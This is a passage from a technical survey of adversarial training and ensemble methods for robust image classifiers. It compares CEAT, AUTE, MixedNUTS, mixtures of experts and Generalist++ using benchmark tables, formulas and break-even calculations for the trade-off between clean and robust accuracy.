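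Their alternative compares the model's output on an altered picture with the true probabilities for that same picture. Nobody knows those probabilities for real images. But if the measure of error is a distance in the strict sense, so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the usual loss R and the ideal one R* satisfy

$$\left|R - C\right| \;\le\; R^{*} \;\le\; R + C$$

where C is the average, over all inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering R at first brings R* down too. Once R falls below C, the left-hand side starts to grow. With C = 0.12 and R = 0.05, the ideal error must be at least 0.07. In a one-dimensional test where C was about 0.12, the ideal error began to rise at roughly that point while the training loss kept falling.

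Neither the Kullback–Leibler divergence nor squared distance is a distance in this sense. But Pang and colleagues extend the result to increasing functions of a distance, which include squared distance.

The two measures also differ on pictures where an attack succeeds completely. In a two-class problem, if the true class's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.01, the divergence is 4.5 and the squared distance is 1.92. For a drop from 0.999 to 0.001, the divergence is 6.9 but the squared distance is only 1.99, because it can't exceed 2. Squared distance therefore penalises a model less for the pictures it handles worst.

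Under either measure, penalising instability can lower clean accuracy, because a model can shrink the distance by worsening its output on the clean picture as well as by correcting its output on the altered one. If "dog" has probability 0.9 before the attack and 0.5 after it, the gradient of the squared distance pushes the 0.9 down as strongly as it pushes the 0.5 up.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured this conflict in single networks with a similar penalty on internal features. The penalty and the classification loss had opposing gradients for more than 40% of the parameters. They also found a problem in batch normalisation, the layers that rescale each feature by its mean and spread within the batch. Clean and altered pictures have different statistics, so a layer shared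 between them suits neither.

They dealt with the conflict by treating the clean features as fixed numbers, so that the penalty can move only the altered ones. For the second problem they gave clean pictures their own normalisation layers during training. With one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two changes had these effects:

| Clean features fixed | Separate normalisation | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
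|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93 | 46.50 |
| Yes | No | 82.47 | 45.21 |
| No | Yes | 84.35 | 47.96 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51 | 49.30 |

Holding the clean features fixed doesn't help by itself, probably because it also weakens the penalty and lets the two sets of features drift apart. Both changes together add 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues also improved TRADES this way. CEAT's loss, as printed, lets gradients flow through both outputs, so the same changes could be worth trying there.

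### How much each part of CEAT adds

Li and colleagues ran an ablation with three ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10, λ = 1 and μ = 5:

| Penalties | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| Distance | 83.11 | 59.74 |
| Distance, weighted by disagreement | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| Distance and clean error | 85.32 | 58.43 |
| Distance and clean error, both weighted (full CEAT) | 85.74 | 59.25 |

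The plain distance penalty provides most of the robustness gain, raising accuracy under PGD by 3.4 points but lowering clean accuracy by 2.4. Weighting the penalty by disagreement recovers 0.9 points of clean accuracy and adds another 0.7 under PGD. The clean penalty then raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.2. Compared with using no penalties, full CEAT gains 2.9 points under PGD and maintains clean accuracy.

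Li and colleagues say the exponential factor plays an important role, but it adds less than a percentage point to clean or robust accuracy. The factor is also never below 1, so including it strengthens the penalties overall as well as redistributing them. A control with a larger unweighted penalty would have separated the two effects.

Other evidence also suggests that this kind of weighting may not help much. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Alignment* that researchers disagree about whether to give pictures near the decision boundary more or less weight in training. They tested a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counting a picture as near the boundary if the network classified it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could fool it. Changing how strongly they attacked these pictures in training hardly affected robust accuracy but did affect clean accuracy. Weakening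 the attacks on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

That casts doubt on the premise that pictures near the boundary matter most for robustness. It doesn't test CEAT directly, though, because CEAT changes the weight of a penalty, not the strength of the attack.

GAIRAT, an earlier weighting method, gives an adversarial example more weight the fewer PGD steps it takes to fool the network. Its reported accuracy under 20-step PGD was 53.8%, seven points above plain adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's raw scores by 10 when computing the attack, and the accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same change weakened attacks on the plainly trained network, so GAIRAT turned out to be the less robust of the two. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial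 Training* (2023) also found that existing reweighting methods fail to give significant robustness against stronger attacks.

CEAT may avoid the worst of this because it weights only the penalties, not the cross-entropy on altered pictures. It also keeps 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a loss that rescaling can't affect. Even so, PGD is a poor guide to setting μ, because raising μ from 2 to 6 with λ fixed at 1 improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

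Li and colleagues also added CEAT's penalties to six earlier ensemble methods:

| Method | Clean, before → after (%) | AutoAttack, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19 → 83.60 | 36.05 → 42.97 |
| GAL | 79.64 → 82.42 | 34.70 → 44.15 |
| TRS | 80.38 → 79.26 | 39.06 → 45.74 |
| DVERGE | 85.38 → 85.64 | 44.27 → 47.26 |
| LAFED | 86.94 → 85.67 | 46.04 → 48.40 |
| FASTEN | 81.21 → 81.48 | 47.71 → 48.57 |

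On average, accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 4.9 points and clean accuracy hardly changes. The least robust methods gain the most. None of the six reaches the 51.75% that the same penalties give on top of plain adversarial training, so there is little reason to start from one of them if robustness is the aim. Adding a fourth ResNet-20 to CEAT, or mixing networks of 20, 26 and 32 layers, brought its accuracy to about 53% under AutoAttack and 85% on clean images.

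### AUTE: learning from peers and forgetting easy examples

Huang and colleagues train the base models in turn. While one model trains, the others stay fixed and their combined prediction serves as a second target, alongside the label. This part of the method, peer alignment, has the loss

$$\left(1-h^i(\tilde{x})\right)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(h^i(\tilde{x}),\,P^i(\tilde{x})\right)$$

where Pⁱ is the combined prediction of the other models and hⁱ(x̃) in the first bracket is model i's confidence, presumably in the true class. The bracket is there because the larger group isn't always right. Huang and colleagues found adversarial examples that a single model classified correctly and its peers did not. If a model already gives the true class 0.9, the weight on alignment is 0.1 and it has little reason to copy a mistake. If it gives the true class 0.2, the weight is 0.8.

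The other part, self-unlearning, depends on the margin D, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. Huang and colleagues multiply the classification loss by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1-D & \text{if } D < M\\ -\gamma D & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where M is a threshold and γ a small constant. Suppose M = 0.2. An altered picture of a dog with 0.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat" has a margin of −0.5 and a weight of 1.5. If "dog" has 0.45 and "cat" 0.35, the margin is 0.1 and the weight 0.9. In both cases training raises the probability of "dog". If "dog" has 0.8 and "cat" 0.15, the margin is 0.65 and the weight is negative, so training gently lowers the probability of "dog" until the margin drops below the threshold. (Huang and colleagues call this a form of cross-entropy, but their printed formula leaves out the logarithm. The direction of the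 push is the same either way.)

Huang and colleagues train against confident right answers, whereas the penalty on mistakes in iGAT restrains only confident wrong ones. They argue that a small network uses up capacity in becoming ever more certain about easy examples, and that it could use this capacity on harder ones. They build on Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training needlessly widens the margin in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy.

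The ablation used three ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10. Average robust accuracy covers ten-step PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, and AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 76.7 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Alignment only | 79.0 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| Unlearning only | 78.4 | 54.4 | 56.1 | 52.0 |
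| Both | 78.0 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 53.5 |

Alignment alone raises clean accuracy by 2.3 points and the robust average by 0.9. Unlearning alone raises clean accuracy by 1.7 points and the robust average by 5.0. Adding alignment to unlearning raises the robust average by another 0.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.4, so it is hardly worth adding for the sake of the robust average.

Unlearning gains 6.2 points under PGD but only half as much under AutoAttack, so part of its apparent robustness comes from making PGD less effective. Adding alignment leaves the PGD figure unchanged and raises the AutoAttack figure by 1.5 points. Unlearning is still the better choice for a builder who can run only one of the two parts.

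Lower confidence alone doesn't explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues replaced unlearning with label smoothing, which trains a model to be less than fully certain about every picture, the robust average fell to between 48.5% and 49.2%, slightly below plain adversarial training. Smoothing weakens the target even for pictures the model still gets wrong, whereas unlearning gives those pictures more weight and lowers confidence only on the ones the model already classifies comfortably.

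In tests with five models, varying the threshold M between 0.01 and 1 changed clean accuracy by no more than about half a point, but robust accuracy fell as M rose. Increasing the weight on alignment with peers first raised both accuracies, then lowered them.

The full method compares well with AROW, the strongest baseline on average in most of these tests. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent:

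| Images | Base models | AUTE | AROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Three ResNet-20 | 78.0 / 53.5 | 76.2 / 51.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Eight ResNet-20 | 80.1 / 56.4 | 77.4 / 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three ResNet-18 | 82.1 / 61.3 | 82.4 / 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three WideResNet-34-10 | 85.1 / 62.6 | 85.8 / 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Three ResNet-18 | 59.3 / 32.0 | 58.4 / 31.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Three ResNet-18 | 52.5 / 25.3 | 50.6 / 25.0 |

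(Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images 64 pixels square.)

On CIFAR-10, the gain under AutoAttack is between 2.2 and 3.8 points, though clean accuracy falls slightly with larger networks. On the image datasets with more classes, the gain is a point or less. The ensemble of three WideResNets is 4.6 points more robust than the best single WideResNet-34-10 on RobustBench trained without extra or synthetic images, with almost the same clean accuracy.

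The eight-model result needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the ensemble's accuracy is 56.4% under AutoAttack but 55.6% under 100-step PGD, and AutoAttack should normally give the lower number. The five-model ensemble has the same problem. Some gains are also larger in the paper's text than in its tables. For example, the three-model gain over AROW is 3.5 points in the text but 3.0 in the tables.

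### When base models should agree

Alignment makes the models' whole predictions more similar, including the wrong-class probabilities that ADP pushes apart. When Huang and colleagues replaced alignment with ADP, clean and robust accuracy both fell below those of plain adversarial training.

CEAT does neither, using disagreement only to decide where a model should be most stable. It has no diversity term, yet attacks on one of its models succeeded less often against the others than in any of the six methods Li and colleagues compared. Models that withstand attacks aimed at them often also withstand attacks aimed at other models in the ensemble. This fits Bui and colleagues' finding that their most robust pair of models also failed on mostly the same pictures.

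Both studies suggest that models should agree on the true class, on both attacked and clean images, and that forcing them to differ elsewhere is a poor use of small networks. When models disagree, the correct one should keep its prediction, which AUTE's confidence weight protects. Removing that weight lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 53.5% to 52.5% and raised clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

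The ablations used only small networks on CIFAR-10, and larger networks might have the capacity to be both accurate and different from one another. Huang and colleagues tried only one version of ADP. None of these experiments combined CEAT's weighting with alignment, so it's unclear whether the gains would add up.

### What a point of clean accuracy buys

Li and colleagues report CEAT at two settings of its weights:

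| Images | λ, μ | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5, 1 | 89.14 | 52.07 | 46.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 5 | 85.74 | 59.25 | 51.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5, 1 | 63.90 | 29.17 | 24.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1, 5 | 59.90 | 32.18 | 27.72 |

On CIFAR-10, moving from the first setting to the second lowers clean accuracy by 3.40 points and raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.01 points, or about 1.5 points gained for each point lost. The ratio is higher under PGD, at 2.1. On CIFAR-100, it is only 0.9 under AutoAttack.

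The move changes both weights at once, but AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly as μ rose, so most of the gain probably comes from lowering λ. A setting such as λ = 1 and μ = 2 might do as well or better.

An exchange rate describes movement along a trade-off curve and not how high the curve lies. Plain adversarial training has such a curve too, because a builder can simply change the budget of the training attacks. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested each version with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

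| Training budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 20.50 | |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 28.68 | 4.1 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 | 3.0 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 1.5 |

The last step has a rate of 1.5, not far below CEAT's 2.1 under the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-100 both rates are about 0.75. CEAT's weights therefore do not trade one accuracy for the other at an unusually favourable rate, and CEAT helps only to the extent that its whole curve lies higher. At λ = 1 and μ = 5 it does, because the ensemble gains robustness over Li and colleagues' baseline without losing clean accuracy. At λ = 5 and μ = 1, clean accuracy is 3.6 points above the baseline but PGD accuracy is 4.3 points below it, which could be a move along the baseline's curve.

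Training attacks can also be too strong. Wang and Liu report a test of ReBAT, a method for single networks, in which the training budget rose to 10/255 partway through. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell by 4.5 points, from 82.09% to 77.57%, while AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, from 50.72% to 50.91%.

### Turning an exchange rate into a choice

Which setting is better depends on how many inputs an attacker will alter. If that share is s, expected accuracy is

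$$(1-s)\times\text{clean accuracy} + s\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

Two settings break even when

$$s = \frac{\text{clean points lost}}{\text{clean points lost} + \text{robust points gained}}$$

For CEAT on CIFAR-10, the break-even share of altered inputs is 3.40 / (3.40 + 5.01), or about 40%. If attackers alter 10% of inputs, the setting with higher clean accuracy has an expected accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 82.3% for the more robust setting. If they alter 60%, the expected accuracies are 63.7% and 65.3%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the break-even share is 53%. ReBAT's stronger training attack would improve expected accuracy only if attackers altered at least 96% of inputs.

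The break-even share also depends on the choice of test. With the PGD figures, CEAT's break-even share on CIFAR-10 would be 32%. A builder who expected attacks on 35% of inputs would choose the robust setting if they relied on PGD and the clean one if they relied on AutoAttack.

Researchers often reduce the trade-off to one number, such as the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy in Waseda and colleagues' tables or the mean of the two in Wang and Liu's. Ranking methods by either number amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked, and few systems face a rate anything like that.

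Most image classifiers probably face attacks on far less than 40% of their inputs, but that doesn't settle the matter in favour of the cleaner setting, because the same reasoning would rule out adversarial training altogether. In the DVERGE experiments, an ordinarily trained ensemble of three ResNet-20 models had an accuracy of 93.9% on clean inputs and 0% under attack. That ensemble is more accurate overall than CEAT's cleaner setting whenever attackers alter fewer than about 9% of inputs.

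This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust gain counts ten times as much, and the share of attacked inputs at which CEAT's two settings break even drops from 40% to about 6%. The actual share can also change after release, because attackers have more reason to try when attacks work. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the full perturbation budget, whereas weaker attacks would favour the cleaner setting more often.

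### Setting the weights step by step

1. Train the ensemble with plain adversarial training, a separate loss for each model and every penalty weight at zero. Repeat this with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.
2. Set aside part of the training images for tuning. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, keep 20%, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images.
3. Raise one weight at a time, for example to 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and leave the others alone.
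4. Measure clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at each value, and plot the pairs.
5. Drop any setting that another one beats on both accuracies. The rest form the trade-off curve.
6. Compare this curve with the one from changing only the training budget. If it isn't higher, leave the penalty out.
7. Use the break-even share to pick a point, retrain on all the training images, and run the final test once.

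Three ResNet-20 models trained on CIFAR-10 without penalties reached 85.5% clean accuracy in Li and colleagues' paper and 76.7% in Huang and colleagues' paper. This gap of almost nine points is larger than the effect of any penalty on clean accuracy in either paper, so comparing CEAT's 85.7% clean and 51.8% AutoAttack accuracy with AUTE's 78.0% and 53.5% doesn't reliably show which method is better.

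Learning rate and similar settings belong in the first step too. Zimmer and Karame varied them in ordinarily trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 models. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy on transferred examples from 0% to 48%, but reduced it from 37% to 26% under Square Attack and from 95% to 87% on clean images. They did not study adversarial training, but a change of that size could easily hide a penalty's effect or be mistaken for it. They finally chose the most robust setting that lost no more than 5% of clean accuracy, which is a simpler rule for anyone who can't estimate the share of attacked inputs.

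AutoAttack is slow, and using a small sample in the fourth step saves time, but a small sample can only rule out bad settings, not choose between good ones. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, enough to hide the whole effect of CEAT's disagreement weighting. With all 10,000 held-out images, it is 0.5 points.

Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations that work well together, so a few joint changes around the best values are worth testing at the end. In CEAT, μ sets both the strength of the penalty and how sharply it concentrates on disagreement, so a sweep over μ can't show which of the two helped. Before tuning, μ should be split into one number for the strength and another for the exponent, and so should λ.

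Some methods avoid part of the search for weights. Waseda and colleagues set the weight of the adversarial loss to the clean training accuracy of the previous epoch, and the weight of the clean loss to the remainder, so at 80% accuracy the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With a ResNet-18, this gave 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% PGD accuracy, about as good as their best manual settings. But the method gives only one trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which may not suit the expected share of attacks.

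*Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that with a fixed weight, each new point on the trade-off curve requires training from scratch. It proposes a single network that takes the weight as an extra input. Hou and Liu do something similar with the perturbation budget, using 4.6% more parameters. Their ResNet-18 has 93.85% clean accuracy and 11.68% accuracy under PGD when set for no attack, and 87.44% and 45.16% when set for a budget of 8/255. An operator could change the setting as attacks become more or less common, but these results are for single networks, and the network can't select the right setting for each input automatically.

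## Dividing clean and adversarial work between different models

Most ensembles so far train every base model to withstand attack, so each model loses some clean accuracy. A builder can instead train one model for clean images and another for attacked ones. Since nobody knows in advance which images an attacker has altered, the builder must then combine the two models by mixing their outputs, adding a network that weights or selects models for each image, or averaging their parameters into a single network.

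### Mixing the outputs

For each class j, let C and R be the probabilities from the clean and the robust model. With a fixed weight a between 0 and 1, the mixture is

$$h_j(x) = (1-a)\,C_j(x) + a\,R_j(x)$$

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) mixed models in this way in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. Their clean ResNet-18 had 95.28% accuracy on clean data and 0.10% under 20-step PGD. A short argument shows when a clean model this vulnerable can't ruin the mixture's accuracy under attack.

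Suppose the robust model is right, and its probability for the true class y exceeds its probability for any other class k by at least m, whatever the attacker does within the budget. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
h_y - h_k &= (1-a)(C_y - C_k) + a(R_y - R_k)\\
&\ge -(1-a) + a\,m
\end{aligned}$$

because the worst the clean model can do is give the wrong class 1 and the true class 0. The mixture is therefore right whenever

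$$m > \frac{1-a}{a}$$

At a = 0.5, no margin is large enough. The robust model needs a margin of about 0.67 at a = 0.6, 0.43 at 0.7, and 0.11 at 0.9. The bound can't be improved without assuming something about the clean model. It is also a reason to mix probabilities rather than raw scores, because raw scores have no upper limit and a confident wrong model could override any margin.

Here is the mixture at a = 0.6 on three versions of a picture of a dog. Each cell gives the probabilities of "dog" and "cat":

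| Picture | Clean model | Robust model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.98, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.36 |
| Attacked, robust margin 0.93 | 0, 1 | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.57, 0.41 |
| Attacked, robust margin 0.60 | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.45, 0.49 |

In the first row, the clean model's correct prediction outweighs the robust model's wrong, low-confidence one. In the second, the robust model's confidence is high enough for its prediction to outweigh the clean model's. In the third, its confidence is too low, so the clean model's prediction prevails.

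Mixing works well only if robust models usually have low confidence when they are wrong on clean images and high confidence when they are right under attack. The robust ResNet-18 that Bai and colleagues used fits this description. The gap between its top two classes averaged 0.43 when it was wrong on clean images and 0.77 when it was right under AutoAttack. The median gap for correctly classified attacked images was 0.93, so more than half of them seem to clear the threshold at a = 0.6. This is an estimate, because an attack can miss the worst change to an image.

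A proof needs a limit on how fast the robust model's probabilities can change. If no probability changes by more than L times the size of the perturbation, the margin shrinks by at most 2L times that size. If L = 3 and the model's margin on the clean image is 0.9, the margin stays above 0.67 for perturbations up to 0.039, which covers the usual budget of 0.031. Few networks come with such a limit, though researchers have methods for computing one.

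The builder can change the value of a at any time without retraining. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10 models, one trained normally and one trained with TRADES at weight 6. Some values of a gave about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The mixture's curve of clean against robust accuracy lay well above the curve for single networks trained with intermediate TRADES weights, but the mixture requires running two networks.

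### Adjusting the weight for each image

The best weight differs from image to image. If an attacker targets only the robust model, the clean model often still classifies the altered image correctly, so it should get more weight even though the image is adversarial. Adaptive smoothing therefore replaces the fixed weight a with the output of a third network, which takes internal features from both models as input. Both models stay frozen while this network trains on clean and attacked images.

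Attackers can also target the new network by trying to push its output towards the clean model. Bai and colleagues included such attacks in training and let the test attacks use gradients through all three networks. In a test with smaller models on CIFAR-100, the mixture correctly classified 1,173 more of 10,000 clean images than the robust model alone, but 404 fewer of 10,000 images under AutoAttack. Their experiments show that the network can handle the attacks it was trained on, but not how it would perform against a very different one.

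### MixedNUTS: making the robust model's confidence more useful

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network and instead changes the two models' confidence. It gives the clean model's first choice a probability of 1 and every other class 0. This barely helps an attacker, because a clean model under attack is already almost certain of its wrong answer.

MixedNUTS applies a longer transformation to the robust model's raw scores. It rescales them to mean 0 and variance 1 for each image, adds a constant c, pushes low scores towards zero, raises the results to a power p and multiplies them by s. With p = 4 and s = 0.1, scores of 2 and 1 become 1.6 and 0.1 in the last two steps, so the gap grows from 1 to 1.5. Scores of 1.1 and 1 become 0.146 and 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to less than 0.05. The transformation therefore increases the model's confidence where it was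 already high and reduces it where it was low, which is an advantage under the margin rule.

The builder chooses what share of the attacked images that the robust model classifies correctly should stay correct, such as 98.5%. A program tries 512 combinations of s, p and c. For each one, it finds the margin that this share of those images reaches and sets (1 − a)/a to that margin. It picks the combination under which the fewest of the robust model's mistakes on clean images reach the same margin.

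The method first attacks 1,000 images, which took about an hour for CIFAR-100 on one graphics card. The search then takes under ten seconds on a laptop, and only the search has to be repeated if the share is changed later.

The next table compares both methods with the models they combine. ImageNet tests on RobustBench use a smaller budget of 4/255.

| Images | Model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Billions of operations per image |
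|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean model | 98.50 | 0.00 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust model | 93.27 | 71.07 | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 151 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean model | 91.38 | 0.00 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust model | 75.22 | 42.67 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 | 108 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 | 117 |
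| ImageNet | Clean model | 86.18 | 0.00 | 69 |
| ImageNet | Robust model | 78.92 | 59.56 | 68 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 58.50 | 137 |

(On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing used a different robust model from the one listed.)

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model and loses 0.87 points under AutoAttack. By the break-even formula, the robust model alone is better only if attackers alter more than 90% of images. That threshold is 71% for ImageNet and 59% for CIFAR-10, where the robust model was already quite accurate on clean images. Adaptive smoothing gains more clean accuracy than MixedNUTS but loses more robust accuracy, and it beats MixedNUTS on CIFAR-100 if attackers alter fewer than about 41% of images.

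These trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy are much better than any achieved with a penalty in the loss, but part of the gain comes from data. The clean models were trained on larger image collections, which were not necessarily used to train the robust models. This is an advantage for builders, because mixing can use any accurate classifier that already exists, but it means the table can't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the work.

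Bai and colleagues also trained a single TRADES network as large as their mixture on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than the smaller one. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so the comparison is weak.

In every row of the table, the mixture is at best about as robust as the robust model it contains. Averaging two robust networks can raise robust accuracy, but adding a clean network can't be expected to. The hard 0-or-1 output blocks gradients, so Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS through a smooth stand-in.

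### Routing between experts

A mixture of experts is a set of networks with a gate, or router, that assigns each expert a weight for each input. A soft gate uses all the experts, and a hard gate runs only one or a few. The selector in Synergy-of-Experts is a hard gate, but all of its base models train on adversarial examples. The designs below include experts first trained only on clean images.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, used nine ResNet-18 experts and a soft gate:

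1. Train one expert on clean images, four on one-step FGSM attacks with random budgets from 0.01 to 0.09, and four on PGD attacks with a random number of steps from 10 to 50.
2. Add a gate, a small plain network that reads the image and outputs nine weights that sum to 1.
3. Train the gate and all nine experts together for 100 epochs. Each batch contains clean, FGSM and PGD versions of the same images, and the loss applies to the weighted sum of the experts' raw scores.

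The attacks in the third step, and those in the tests, use gradients through the gate as well as the experts. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Model | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.35 | 37.28 |
| One ResNet-18, PGD training | 87.99 | 58.35 |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 81.69 | 62.34 |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19 | 64.70 |

With 100 attack steps and three restarts, the accuracy of Divided We Fall dropped only to 64.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, its accuracy was 92.35% on clean images and 64.08% under 20-step PGD.

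The first row casts doubt on the whole table because it shows an undefended network keeping 37% accuracy under attack. An ordinarily trained network should have almost no accuracy left under this attack, and the one that Bai and colleagues tested kept 0.10%. The attack is probably too weak to measure the other models' robustness. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that they avoided gradient masking because the attack passes through the whole system and accuracy falls as attacks get stronger. Neither point explains the 37%, and they report no AutoAttack results.

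The experiment also doesn't show that the experts stay specialised. In the third step, all nine train on the same mixed batches with one shared loss, and nothing in that loss keeps the clean expert specialised in clean images. Meymani and Razavi-Far don't report the weights the gate assigns or results for a version with the experts frozen. Running nine experts takes about nine times as much computation per image as running one ResNet-18, and full training took about 240 GPU-hours.

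### A clean mixture and a robust mixture

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, combined routing with output mixing. Their dual model has a clean half and a robust half, each with four ResNet-18 experts and a hard gate that runs one expert per image. A fixed weight a, rather than the gates, sets the balance between the two halves' outputs, as in the mixtures above.

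An attack can make a hard gate switch to another expert, which may have had little training on such images. The robust half is therefore trained with an extra TRADES-style penalty on its second-choice expert. In a single mixture of experts, the penalty raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 53.74% to 69.09% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.08% to 77.81%.

The two halves can train separately or jointly. Joint training alternates between two updates. The first trains the robust half on attacked images, and the second trains both halves to classify clean images correctly with their combined output. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a = 0.7 and a budget of 8/255:

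| Training | Clean (%) | PGD on whole model (%) | AutoAttack on whole model (%) | AutoAttack on clean half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 89.81 | 67.81 | 33.64 | 14.34 |
| Joint | 92.29 | 74.62 | 54.55 | 45.55 |

The robust half alone had 54.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, so mixing it with a separately trained clean half lowered accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. This is probably because many of the robust half's correct answers under attack fall short of the 0.43 margin that the margin rule requires for safety at a = 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the robust half lacks confidence. Joint training increased the margins in all ten classes, by 1% to 14%.

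The last column is more troubling. For PGD, the paper defines it as the dual model's accuracy on images altered to fool only its clean half. If the same definition holds for AutoAttack, these images fool the dual model more often than images made by attacking the whole model. An attacker with access to the whole model could also use them, so the jointly trained model's robust accuracy would be at most 45.55%, nine points below its accuracy when the whole model is attacked.

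The hard gates are a likely cause, because an attacker can't use gradients to find out what would happen if a gate picked a different expert. For single mixtures, Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD with a weighted average in place of the hard choice. This lowered the accuracy of a mixture trained on clean images from 52.54% to 46.02%. An attack on its experts alone lowered it to 3.11%, so the smoothed attack was far from the worst case. They report no such test for the dual model.

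### Averaging the parameters

Mixing and routing both need several networks at prediction time. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate networks but end up with only one. The paper extends their 2023 method, Generalist.

Two networks of the same design train side by side, one on clean images and one on adversarial examples. A third set of parameters, the global learner, slowly follows a weighted average of theirs. After each training step,

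$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\left(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.6 in the adversarial network, 0.2 in the clean one and 0.5 in the global learner, with γ = 0.5. The target is 0.4, so one step moves the global value from 0.5 to 0.4999. If the other two values did not change, the global value would reach about 0.44 after 1,000 steps.

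The two networks train independently for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, both restart from the global learner's parameters every few epochs, and each continues training on its own kind of image.

The restarts matter because averaging two networks' parameters can destroy what both have learned. If the first unit in a layer responds to ears in one network and to wheels in the other, the averaged unit responds properly to neither. Restarting the networks from the same point gives them less opportunity to drift apart in this way. Wang and colleagues chose to restart every five epochs after testing a version with three networks. Restarting every epoch left the networks too little time to specialise, and restarting every seven made the merged network slightly worse.

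The table compares the merged network with single networks. "Both losses" means a single network trained on the average of the clean and adversarial losses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, both in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 57.74 / 25.64 |
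| Both losses | 87.34 / 40.06 | 89.27 / 44.81 | 63.75 / 22.98 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 87.88 / 40.32 | 87.20 / 49.81 | 61.47 / 21.63 |
| Generalist++ | 89.09 / 46.07 | 91.03 / 52.91 | 66.66 / 26.86 |

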